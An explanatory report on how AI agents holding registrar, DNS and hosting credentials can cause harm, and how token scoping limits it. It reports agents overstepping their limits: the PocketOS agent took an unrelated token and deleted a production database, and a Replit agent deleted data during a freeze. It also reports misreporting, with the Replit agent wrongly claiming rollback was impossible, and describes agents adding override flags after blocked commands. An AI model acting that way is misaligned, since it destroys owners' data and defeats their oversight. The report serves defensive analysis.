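Switching off automatic renewal has no visible effect for months. Then the registration expires, and anyone can eventually register the name unless the owner notices the reminders and renews in time. Unstoppable Domains lets an agent switch off renewal for up to 50 domains in one call. A model could plausibly do this if asked to "cut what I spend on subscriptions".

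A change of contact details matters because the registered holder, whose name and email address the registrar keeps on file, is entitled to approve or refuse a transfer. A transfer moves the registration to another registrar, where the owner may have no account and staff may be slow to help her. Some registrars also run a marketplace, and Unstoppable Domains offers tools to list domains for sale and accept buyers' offers. Its permission for managing DNS records, `portfolio:write`, also covers sale listings, so an owner who wants an agent to fix the DNS records for her email must also let it list her domain for sale. If she uses an API key instead of OAuth, the agent gets every tool, including checkout.

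The ability to buy names is the least serious of these powers, at least for ordinary names. A .com costs $8.57 a year in Cloudflare's examples, so buying the wrong one costs little, although the purchase cannot be refunded.

### Locks and waiting periods

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, sets the rules for transferring .com and other generic names. Country endings such as .de can have different rules. Under ICANN's *Transfer Policy*, the new registrar sends the registry a request with the domain's transfer code, which works like a password. The old registrar must notify the holder within 24 hours. The transfer goes through unless the old registrar objects within five days, and it may not object merely because the holder failed to reply. A thief who has redirected the holder's email therefore receives the notice instead, and the transfer can go through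 without the holder knowing about it.

Several safeguards outside the agent can stop this.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Whether an API credential can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer lock | Moving the name to another registrar | Yes, if the registrar's API includes unlocking |
| 60-day wait after registration or transfer | Another move | No, but the registrar may choose not to enforce it |
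| 60-day lock after a change of holder | Moving the name after new contact details | Only beforehand, if the registrar offers an opt-out and its API includes it |
| Registry lock | Transfers, deletion, and changes to nameservers and DS records | No |

The *transfer lock* is a registrar setting that many registrars turn on for every new domain. It protects against outsiders, but only weakly against someone who has the owner's credential. ICANN forbids registrars to make unlocking harder than changing the domain's contact details or nameservers, so a registrar that lets an agent change nameservers with only an API key can hardly require a phone call before removing the lock. Unstoppable Domains does not list unlocking among its tools for agents, so its lock should stop the agent itself from transferring a domain.

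A *registry lock* is a paid service the owner orders through her registrar. The registry then refuses changes until an authorised person at the registrar completes a separate check, often by telephone. No API credential can lift the lock, which makes it the strongest protection on the list. Not every registrar sells it. The delay is a nuisance for anyone who changes nameservers often, but a small shop probably does that only every few years.

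None of these locks affects records at the DNS host. *What Is the 60-Day Domain Transfer Lock?* (2026), from another registrar, NiceNIC, explains that changes to DNS records and nameservers are usually separate from transfers, and that a nameserver change does not by itself trigger a 60-day lock. Every safeguard in the table could have been on when the agent wrote the wrong MX record. If an attacker redirects the owner's mail, the safeguards protect her claim to the name but not her passwords.

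The rules are also about to change. ICANN's board approved 47 recommendations on 7 June 2026, though NiceNIC reported in September that they were not yet in force. According to ICANN's *Briefing Materials 1* (2026), registrars will have to block transfers for 720 hours (30 days) after a registration and after each transfer, which is now optional. But the 60-day lock after a change of holder will be removed, along with the requirement that both the old and the new holder confirm the change. The registrar will only have to send a notification within 24 hours, and may let the holder opt out.

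Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to kill off 60-day domain transfer lock*, writes that the old lock was meant to stop thieves from moving stolen names from registrar to registrar, beyond the victim's reach, but that it annoyed people who wanted to keep all their domains in one place. The argument against the notices was that they offer little protection once someone has broken into the holder's mailbox. Tucows, a large registrar group, welcomes the change in OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap* and calls the old process more of a burden than a benefit.

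These points are reasonable for human customers, but an agent with a tool for editing contact details may be able to change the holder's email address without access to her mailbox. At present she would get a request to confirm the change, and it would not take effect if she ignored the request. Under the new rules she would learn of the change afterwards. The 30-day block after a transfer would still stop a thief from transferring the name again, which would give her a month to get the two registrars to discuss the theft.

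### What registrars let agents do

The first version of Cloudflare's Registrar API can search for domain names, check their price and availability, and register them. An agent connected to Cloudflare's MCP server can do all three without further setup. To register a domain, the agent only has to supply the name, because Cloudflare fills in the account's default contact details and payment method. The company plans to add transfers, renewals and contact updates, which would also let agents take slower actions with more serious consequences.

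Cloudflare's API will register a domain even if the agent hasn't asked the user for permission. Cloudflare's documentation instructs agents to ask, but the company says the agent's designer is responsible for making sure they do. In Cloudflare's own example, the user picks a name, sees the price and says yes before the agent buys. *AI agents can now register domains no human required* (webhosting.today, 2026), a trade site article, accurately describes the other possibility, a transaction that no longer needs a person to type a name, pay and click, as it had for thirty years.

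To register a domain through GoDaddy's API, the caller must fill in "consent" fields that record which agreements were accepted and when. GoDaddy's *Register a domain* says a developer's program should show the user the agreements first, but an agent making the call could fill in the fields itself, and on the command line the flag `--agree` is enough. A note for agents in GoDaddy's *How to register a domain* marks registration as not destructive but warns that the charge "is not reversible". A host program that asked for approval only before destructive operations would therefore let an agent register a domain without approval.

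Unstoppable Domains has a similar but more dangerous weakness. Its tool for deleting all of a domain's records requires the value `confirm: true`, which the model can supply itself.

An agent can buy and manage domains and configure DNS through name.com's agent-facing API, which launched in July 2025. According to the setup instructions in *namecom-mcp*, users should expect their AI tool to ask for permission. The request therefore comes from the host program rather than the registrar.

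Porkbun goes furthest towards letting agents manage domains without human involvement. Its MCP server offers tools to register, renew and transfer domains, and to change contacts, nameservers and automatic renewal. The directory entry, Anthropic's *Porkbun* (2026), describes it as "Built for autonomous use" and lists features that support this: Porkbun does not charge twice if an agent repeats a request after an error, owners can restrict a key to certain domains and network addresses, and developers can test in a sandbox without spending money. These are sensible protections against runaway spending and stolen keys, but they do not help if the agent makes a wrong change to a domain it is allowed to manage.

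The argument for letting agents buy domains without a person involved is mostly about convenience. Cloudflare says developers wanted to buy a domain without leaving the program they were working in. Namefi's *How AI Agents Buy Domains Without a Human (2026)* describes the purchase as the same short, mechanical sequence a person would follow at a checkout. The argument is fairly convincing for a ten-dollar name, and a spending limit would deal with most of what could go wrong.

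OSIR, a registrar that sells mainly to users of agents, says in *Domain Registrar MCP Servers in 2026, Compared* (2026) that it holds purchases and other hard-to-reverse actions until someone approves them, and that the agent can neither skip this step nor give the approval itself. The company says this step made it comfortable opening its systems to agents at all. It doesn't specify which DNS changes count as hard to reverse, and the claim that agents can't give the approval comes from OSIR itself.

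101domain's *Domain MCP Server* lists agent tools for editing records and replacing nameservers, but none for buying or transferring domains. An owner can issue a read-only key for audits, or one with the `dns_write` permission for changes, and cannot add permissions to a key later. 101domain puts the limit in the key rather than in the prompt so that it holds whatever anyone asks the agent to do. For high-impact changes, it recommends that a person approve the exact change first, but leaves the customer to arrange this.

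101domain's read-only key would have stopped the agent from writing the wrong MX record, but the owner had asked for a repair, so she would have given it `dns_write`. An approval step would have shown her the new server name before the change. She might not have recognised it as wrong, but she could have compared it with her mail provider's current instructions. However, several of these registrars focus on approval for spending, and changing an MX record is free.

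## Hosting accounts, and agents that destroy data without an attacker

The shop owner's third token gives access to her hosting account. One wrong call made with it can erase years of records and their backups. No attacker was involved in the best-documented cases of such data loss.

An agent can usually do almost everything through a host's API that a person can do through the control panel. Railway, a cloud host, runs its own dashboard on the same API that it offers customers, according to Railway's *Public API*. The table shows what a hosting account can contain, though few accounts contain all of it.

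| Part of the account | What reading it reveals | What changing it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The site's code, uploads, passwords left in old settings files | Break the site or add code that runs for every visitor |
| Databases | Customers, orders, messages | Erase or falsify the business's records |
| Backups | The same data on earlier dates, including what the owner has since deleted | Remove the means of repairing every other mistake |
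| Scheduled jobs | What runs at night, and with which accounts | Repeat a command long after the chat has ended |
| Mailboxes | Letters, invoices, password reset links | Delete mail or forward copies to a stranger |
| DNS zones (all the records of a domain) | Little, since most records are public | Redirect the domain's visitors and mail |
| Stored secrets | Keys to the payment processor and other services | Cut the site off from those services |
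| Billing | Invoices and contact details | Rent expensive machines, or close the account and lose what is in it |

### Access to the code is access to the data

Letting an agent edit a website's files but not open its database protects the data less than it seems to, because the website itself has to read the database. The host gives the running program the database's address and password, usually as *environment variables*, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. An agent that can edit the program can therefore change what it does with them.

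Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* includes instructions for a nightly job that backs up Postgres, a widely used database program. A short script copies the whole database into a file and uploads it to online storage. The script contains no passwords, since Railway supplies the database address and the storage keys as variables each time the job runs. But an agent that could only edit this script could still change the upload line and send every customer record somewhere else.

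New code also often goes live automatically. Railway can deploy a new version as soon as someone sends it to GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code. Since May 2026, each connected service has had a clear switch to turn this on or off, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

On Railway, administrators can restrict an environment (a separate copy of a system, such as the live one). Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that other team members then cannot view its variables or logs, but can still trigger a deployment by sending in code. This hides the secrets from those team members, but presumably not from the code they send, which needs the same variables to work. A reviewer who understands the code can close this gap by reading each change before it goes live.

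### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software with which car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that those firms were using. The founder described what happened on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, writes that the company was using Cursor, a program in which a model writes and runs code, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it went like this:

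1. The agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a copy of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Crane does not say which credential was wrong.
3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database, at Railway.
4. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains.
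5. It sent Railway a single request from the command line.

The part of the request that did the damage was one line long:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The identifier belonged to the production volume, but nothing in the line shows that. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

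The volume's backups disappeared from the dashboard too, so Crane restored the system from the latest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still charging some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

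More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On Sunday, he announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gives the same figure. But Crane had posted to Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a shocked reply. The recovery itself seems to have been quick, with most of the delay coming before the right people at Railway started on it.

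### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens already existed. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token can be limited to one environment of one project. Outside applications can also use OAuth, with permissions the user grants. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and led people towards more access than they needed.

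The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, tried the process and found that a token's type depends on where in the dashboard the customer creates it, and that no screen lets the customer choose which operations to allow. Even the narrowest type can do anything within its environment. Railway's current documentation lists the same types.

So Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment, since a project token for staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane was right that they could not be limited to particular operations. PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, presumably those of its live service, and a project token for the live environment could also have deleted the live database. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is therefore hard to accept for this job.

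The other dispute is about the backups. Crane believed that Railway stored them in the volume itself and that they were gone. He had reason to, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had raised the same danger on Railway's forum well before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The Daily WTF doubts that the backups were ever literally in the same volume.

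The recovery shows that Railway still had the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that it came back "apparently in full". But Crane's belief was reasonable at the time, since the documentation and the dashboard both supported it and Railway could not tell him otherwise for more than a day. Customers cannot count on a similar recovery, because according to Railway's current backup guide, only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume.

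Crane also wants hosts to refuse destructive requests until someone confirms them in a way that an agent cannot complete. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as sufficient proof of intent. It thinks limiting keys and keeping them secret is better protection. Railway's interface had always worked this way, accepting a valid credential as proof of intent, and customers' automated scripts depend on that. But a credential is weak proof of intent when an agent can pick up one that its owner created for another purpose.

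### What Railway changed

Railway responded by delaying deletions rather than requiring confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard could already recover it for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Within a week of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to that interface. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can access. Existing scripts still work with the delay, and customers who notice a deletion in time can undo it.

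Abdelwahab's statement that the problem "can't happen moving forward" holds for a deleted volume if somebody notices within 48 hours. That window does not help if an agent wipes a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, posted on Railway's forum on 7 May, after the change, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a production volume replaced by accident. The reply said that Railway emails a restoration link for a deleted volume, but that there was "unfortunately no path forward" for a wiped one.

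Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects to share, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent gets only a fixed set of tools. He concludes that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there, but this claims too much, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

At PocketOS the agent ran a terminal command with a token from a file, rather than going through the MCP server. Information Age reports that when critics told Crane he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction may matter for blame, but it makes little difference to the risk, because an agent that can run commands on a computer can use any credential in any file it can open there. If the shop owner keeps an old hosting token in a notes file on the laptop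 where her agent works, a list of the agent's access should include that token as well as the three she connected on purpose.

The Daily WTF blames PocketOS too, for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it and for relying on its host for backups. The three-month-old copy suggests the company once kept its own backups and then stopped.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Two other cases have detailed public accounts. In the first, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) bases its report on his posts and the response of Replit's chief executive. In the second, Grigorev, the engineer who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, lost its infrastructure on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is his hour-by-hour account.

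| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing without approval during a code freeze | Delete only the newly created duplicates | A routine job in staging |
| Credential | The agent's built-in access to the live database | The AWS access on Grigorev's computer | An account-wide token from an unrelated file |
| Action | Deleted the live database | Ran a command that destroys everything on a list | Deleted the production volume |
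| Loss | Records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The whole platform, with 2.5 years of coursework | Three months of bookings and sign-ups |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data by hand | AWS restored it after 24 hours | Railway restored it after about two days |
| Vendor's position | Chief executive called it "unacceptable" | No dispute, and Grigorev blames himself | Railway disputes Crane's account of tokens and backups |

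Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Afterwards the agent told him that the rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. It was wrong, and he got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would do the most to prevent a repeat, because it does not depend on the agent obeying a freeze.

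Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the resources it manages, and its `destroy` command removes everything on that list. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. When he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deploy a small website, Terraform had no state file to read, so it treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again.

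He noticed and stopped it. He then told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those, one at a time, with Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two. When the agent unpacked it, the old state file, which listed the whole live course platform, replaced the new one. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job this way and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded sensible to Grigorev, who thought the state file still listed only duplicates. The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backup snapshots.

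The agent announced the command before running it, so Grigorev could have objected. He had also ignored the agent's advice to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the platform's. Combining them saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, and he reads every plan and types destructive commands himself. He has also added backups outside Terraform's control, and an automatic job builds a new database from Amazon's regular backup every night to check that the backup can be restored.

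In all three cases the data still existed after the customer had reason to think it was gone. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console, and Railway had copies that its dashboard did not show. An owner whose data disappears should therefore ask the host's support staff at once, before an agent or anyone else starts rebuilding in the same account. However, the people who wrote up these incidents had an audience, and a large one may have helped Crane get an answer. A small shop might wait longer or find that its data can't be recovered.

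Other reports are less detailed. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that was asked to add one field to a database design and dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to the production database. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about a production server that held a finished season.

### Overstepping

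An agent *oversteps* when it tries to complete its task by doing something the user did not ask for and would have expected to be consulted about first. Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to make the website faster. The agent finds that the disk is nearly full and deletes the older backups to make room. The site may well get faster, but she has lost backups that she would never have considered part of the job.

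If the agent had deleted the backups because of an instruction planted in hidden text in a product review, the deletion would have served the review's author. If she had told it to "clear out the old stuff" and it had assumed that included the backups, it would have misread an ambiguous request but still been doing the task as it understood it. An overstepping agent may understand the task fully and still go beyond it.

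PocketOS fits the definition, though less neatly than the headlines suggest. Crane's account involves no outsider, and the job did not call for a deletion. But developers routinely delete and rebuild things in staging, so removing a staging volume might count as part of the work. The agent's use of the token fits more clearly. PocketOS had created the token for domains and left it in an unrelated file. The agent used it to get past an obstacle in another job, which no developer would expect a new colleague to do without asking.

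The agent also seems to have mistaken the volume for a staging volume. If it had been a staging volume, the agent would still have overstepped, but perhaps no one would have noticed. People probably hear about overstepping mainly when it coincides with another error, so public incidents are likely to be a small part of the total.

The Replit deletion was clearly outside the task, because Lemkin had forbidden changes. It is less clear whether the agent was trying to complete the task. Grigorev's case was mostly a mistake. He had asked for a deletion, the agent chose a broader method and told him so, and both were wrong about what was on the list.

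The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Screening what an agent reads can catch planted instructions, and asking the user can settle an ambiguous request. Neither would have helped much at PocketOS, where the request was clear and no hostile text was involved. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, but they did not prevent the deletion, and he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". For overstepping, as in the smart-home test by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, the surest safeguard is to limit what the agent's tools and credentials can do.

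Ordinary software can lead an agent to overstep. Prisma points out that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. A person who reads "data loss" may stop to think, but an agent trying to get the command to succeed may just add the option. The agent is following text it has just read, but that text is meant to help human users and is not a planted instruction.

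### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

The reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons because the model generated it as a likely continuation of the conversation so far, which included its safety rules, the deletion command and Crane's question. When a list of rules forbidding disasters is followed by a question about why one happened, an admission of having broken the rules is a very likely continuation. The reply did not draw on a separate memory of what had led to the command. The Daily WTF remarks that with the right question the agent would also confess to killing John F. Kennedy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise notes that the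 statement reads like a confession but shows no real grasp of the consequences.

The confession itself contains a reason to doubt it. One of the rules that the agent admitted to breaking forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway, not a git command. The deletion may have gone against the spirit of the rule, but it did not break the rule as written. The Replit agent was wrong about something simpler when it told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

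Some of what an agent admits may still be true. Crane could check the session's log to see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, which file the token came from and what command the agent ran. That evidence does not depend on the agent's apology. The log is less useful for establishing purpose, which the definition of overstepping requires. At PocketOS, the best evidence of purpose is the order of events, in which the agent met an obstacle, searched for a token and then deleted the volume. Any notes the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence than its answer to an angry question, though such notes can also be incomplete.

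### How often it happens

According to Information Age, researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other American universities gave agents access to file systems, email and other accounts, and reported in February 2026 that the results included destructive system-level actions. The study confirms beyond anecdotes that agents overstep, but neither it nor the reported incidents show how often this happens in ordinary use.

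Before releasing a model, developers measure roughly how often it takes destructive actions, and publish the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards for its coding models have included a score for avoiding such actions. In the tests, the model is given jobs such as tidying a folder, where the quickest method would destroy someone else's work. Scores had improved by early 2026 but were still not perfect. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, describes a similar episode from internal use, in which the model lacked a login and used someone else's token instead of asking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has checked whether models attack targets outside their assignment in simulated hacking tasks, and found large differences between them.

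These results do not translate directly into a risk for the shop owner. Testers choose situations that tempt the model, which raises the rate, and some tests run without safeguards that customers would have. On the other hand, she will give her agent far more jobs than any one test contains. If it oversteps with probability *p* on each job, and the jobs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* jobs is

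1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the agent oversteps on one job in a thousand, an invented rate, and does three jobs a day, the chance of at least one overstep in a year is about two in three. Most oversteps would be minor, such as restarting a server or changing a setting. But her hosting token gives access to both the database and the backups, so one serious overstep could delete both.

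## Credential scope: what a token permits and what the task needs

The shop owner's agent doesn't need the power to delete backups in order to speed up her website, but her hosting token includes it. Let *P* be the set of operations that a credential permits and *T* the set that the task needs. The credential's *scope* is the whole of *P*, and its *excess authority* is

*E* = *P* \ *T*

which means everything in *P* that is not also in *T*. Each element of these sets is one complete operation, such as "create an address record at this name, with this value". If *T* contains something that *P* lacks, the service refuses the call and somebody soon complains. Excess authority causes no errors, so people can overlook it for years, as PocketOS did with the token it had created for managing domains. The *principle of least privilege* is the rule that *E* should be as small as possible.

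### Ways to narrow a credential

| Dimension | A limit the shop owner might want | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Create records, but not delete them | A new record with the wrong value |
| Resource | Only the domain example.com | Any change within that domain |
| Environment | Only the test copy of the website | Damage to anything the test copy shares with the live one |
| Duration | Expires after an hour | Anything that happens within the hour |
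| Rate or spending | Ten changes a day, 20 dollars a month | One bad change, if it is free |
| Who may use it | Only requests from her office network | The agent's own mistakes, if it runs in her office |

Few services offer all six, and the same word can mean different things on different services. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley explain in *Securing non-human identities* that Cloudflare builds each policy from a principal (who is acting), a role (what they may do) and a scope (where they may do it). Cloudflare's "scope" is therefore only the resource row of the table, while an OAuth scope usually names an operation as well.

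### One subdomain, three keys

Suppose the owner's DNS account holds three domains with 25 records in total, 12 of them under example.com. She asks the agent to add a subdomain for gift vouchers, gifts.example.com, on her server at 198.51.100.70. The task needs one new A record with that address.

| | Account-wide key | Key for the example.com zone | Key that can only create an A record at gifts.example.com |
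|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records it can change or delete | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Other names where it can add records | Any in three domains | Any in one domain | None |
| Record types | All | All | A only |
| Addresses it accepts for the new name | Any | Any | Any |
| Powers beyond DNS | Billing, members, new keys | None | None |

Cloudflare still has an account-wide key of this kind, a "legacy" key with full access. That access includes editing billing, changing who belongs to the account, and creating API tokens, each of which Cloudflare also lists as a separate permission. The power to create tokens is especially dangerous because a thief could make a token that might still work after the owner cancelled the stolen key.

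The narrowest key looks almost perfect, but a plain count of its excess authority is enormous. An A record holds a 32-bit address, so the key permits 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different values, and only one of them is right. The number of operations in *E* is therefore a poor measure of danger. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that operation *a* would do, an attacker who controls the agent can choose the worst one available:

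worst single call = max *h*(*a*) over all *a* in *P*

The worst call an agent could make with the zone key might redirect the shop's mail to a stranger, who could then read the owner's password reset links. With the narrowest key, the worst call would put the stranger's page at gifts.example.com. He could get a valid certificate for that address and ask customers for their card numbers, which is still serious, but he could not read the reset links.

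The risk of an accident depends on how likely the agent is to make each wrong call, and narrowing the key may hardly change that. All three keys would let the agent publish 198.51.100.7 instead of 198.51.100.70 by dropping the final zero.

### What DNS hosts let a customer specify

The owner cannot get a Cloudflare token limited to a single DNS record. The DNS-editing template in Cloudflare's *API token templates* grants "DNS Write" on a zone, and the company's list of permissions has nothing narrower. She can limit the token to certain zones, set an expiry date and restrict the network addresses that may use it. In April 2026, Hutchings and colleagues announced permissions for more kinds of individual resource, but these control who may enter a company's internal applications and do not cover DNS records.

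DNScale, a smaller host, can limit a key to exact names within a zone, according to its *DNS-name-scoped API keys*. These keys don't restrict record types, so a key for gifts.example.com could also create a mail record there. A key for the bare name example.com would cover both the shop's web address and its mail.

Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, allows the most detail. AWS's *Using IAM policy conditions for fine-grained access control* lists conditions on a record's name, its type and the action, which can be `CREATE`, `DELETE` or `UPSERT` (create the record, or replace it if it exists). Adapted to the gift vouchers, the permission looks like this:

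```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "route53:ChangeResourceRecordSets",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:route53:::hostedzone/Z12345",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "route53:ChangeResourceRecordSetsNormalizedRecordNames": ["gifts.example.com"],
      "route53:ChangeResourceRecordSetsRecordTypes": ["A"],
      "route53:ChangeResourceRecordSetsActions": ["CREATE"]
    }
  }
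}
```

One request to Route 53 can contain several changes, and `ForAllValues` requires every change to meet the condition. Without `ForAllValues`, an agent might get a forbidden change through by including it in the same request as a permitted one.

Amazon advises Route 53 customers to list what they allow rather than what they forbid, because a mistake in a rule that forbids changes can go unnoticed. Route 53 compares names in a fixed form, with lowercase letters and no final dot, so a name the owner types with a capital letter matches nothing. If her rule allows changes to that name, the mistake blocks the agent and she finds out. If her rule forbids them, the agent can still make the changes.

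If the owner leaves out `UPSERT` and the agent creates the record with the wrong address, she has to correct it herself. If she allows `UPSERT`, the agent can fix its mistake, but it can also redirect the subdomain at any later time. Amazon lists no condition on a record's value, so she cannot restrict the record to 198.51.100.70.

### Keeping certificate renewal away from the rest of the domain

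Certificate renewal is a common reason for giving software far more DNS access than it needs. For each renewal, the software only has to publish a TXT record at `_acme-challenge.example.com`. Frank (2026) says in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, an announcement from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, that automating this often means spreading DNS credentials throughout a customer's systems. If the DNS host offers only zone-wide keys, anyone holding one of those credentials can also redirect the domain's mail.

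The owner can avoid this by delegating the validation record to a separate zone. Certify The Web, which makes certificate software, gives an example with a zone called auth.example.org:

1. The owner creates the zone and uses it for nothing else.
2. She adds one CNAME record, which makes `_acme-challenge.example.com` an alias for `_acme-challenge.auth.example.org`.
3. She gives the certificate software a key for auth.example.org only.
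4. At each renewal, the software writes its TXT record in that zone. The authority looks up the name under example.com, follows the alias and finds the record.

The key can no longer change anything in example.com, but anyone who has it can still get a certificate for that domain, which is what the key is for. To use the certificate, they would also have to divert the shop's visitors, which the key doesn't let them do.

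Let's Encrypt is also adding a method that needs no repeated DNS changes. In the draft standard, *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026), the owner publishes one lasting TXT record that identifies the certificate authority and her account with it. The renewal software then needs no DNS key, but she has to guard the key to that account more carefully.

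### When the narrowest key is still dangerous

One of Amazon's examples of a tightly limited policy allows someone to create or edit the MX record of example.com and nothing else. The policy is excellent by the usual standards, but it grants the only permission an agent would need to redirect all of the domain's incoming mail to a stranger.

A mail repair like the shop owner's needs at least this much access. Moving a website to another server or deleting an old database also requires a dangerous permission. Least privilege can remove permissions a task does not need, but it cannot ensure that the agent uses the rest correctly.

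Services also bundle permissions that the customer cannot separate. 101domain mentions no permission for changing nameservers apart from `dns_write`, so a key that can correct a typo in a TXT record can probably also move the whole domain to other nameservers. Cloudflare's hosting products may have a similar problem. Evolving Cyber's *Cloudflare Workers and Pages Have No Per-Resource Access Control*, an undated blog post, says a token for one website project covers every such project in the account. Cloudflare may have changed this since, though its April list of new permissions for individual resources doesn't include these products.

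Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. The NSA describes an MCP server for GitHub to which users gave blanket access to all their code, public and private. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy confidential material from a private repository into a public one. Reading private code and writing to a public project are both ordinary permissions, but a single credential that grants both can be used to publish secrets.

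An agent that holds three tokens with scopes *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ can do everything in *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ *P*₃, and can use the result of a call made with one token in a call made with another. The shop owner's agent can read customer data with the hosting token and publish it in a TXT record with the DNS token, which neither token would allow alone.

### When nobody knows the task in advance

Least privilege is easiest to apply to software that does the same thing every night. The shop owner, however, wants to type "the site is slow, have a look", and the cause could be a full disk, a bad DNS record or a badly written database query. Nobody can tell which beforehand, so *T* is unknown when she creates the token.

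The usual response is to grant broad permissions, because an agent that keeps being refused access is not much use for finding faults, and narrow tokens take time to set up and replace. Redbridgenet, a company with two Cloudflare accounts, got tired of clicking through dozens of permission rows. Its *Minting Cloudflare API tokens from code* (2026) describes a script that creates one token for both accounts, so that there is only one secret to store. The script deliberately leaves out billing, user management and token management. That is a sensible compromise, because hardly any technical task needs those powers, and they would let an intruder make himself hard to remove. An agent holding the token can presumably still break everything else in both accounts.

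Refusing an agent's request can make it look for another way to do the task, as the credential mismatch at PocketOS seems to have done. A narrow token might have the same effect if the agent can also find a broad one. This is a reason to grant broad access at the start, but it is a better reason to remove the broad token.

Those who favour least privilege reply that the owner can set permissions for each task and let them expire quickly. JumpCloud's *What Is OAuth 2.1 Scope Negotiation (MCP)?* describes an agent that requests the minimum permissions immediately before each call. JumpCloud has an interest in the idea because it sells identity management, but the reasoning is sound with regard to theft. If a ten-minute job uses a token valid for a year, the token is unnecessary for more than 99.99 percent of that time. Nordic APIs' *Just-in-Time Authorization* discusses forgotten accounts and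 credentials that should have expired, and points out that OAuth has historically relied on long-lived tokens and fixed scopes.

Token expiry does little against an agent's own mistakes, since even a one-minute token would have lasted long enough for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Somebody also has to decide what each task needs. If the agent requests its own permissions and a program grants them automatically, an agent following planted instructions will request whatever those instructions require. The decision has to come from the owner or from a rule that the agent cannot change.

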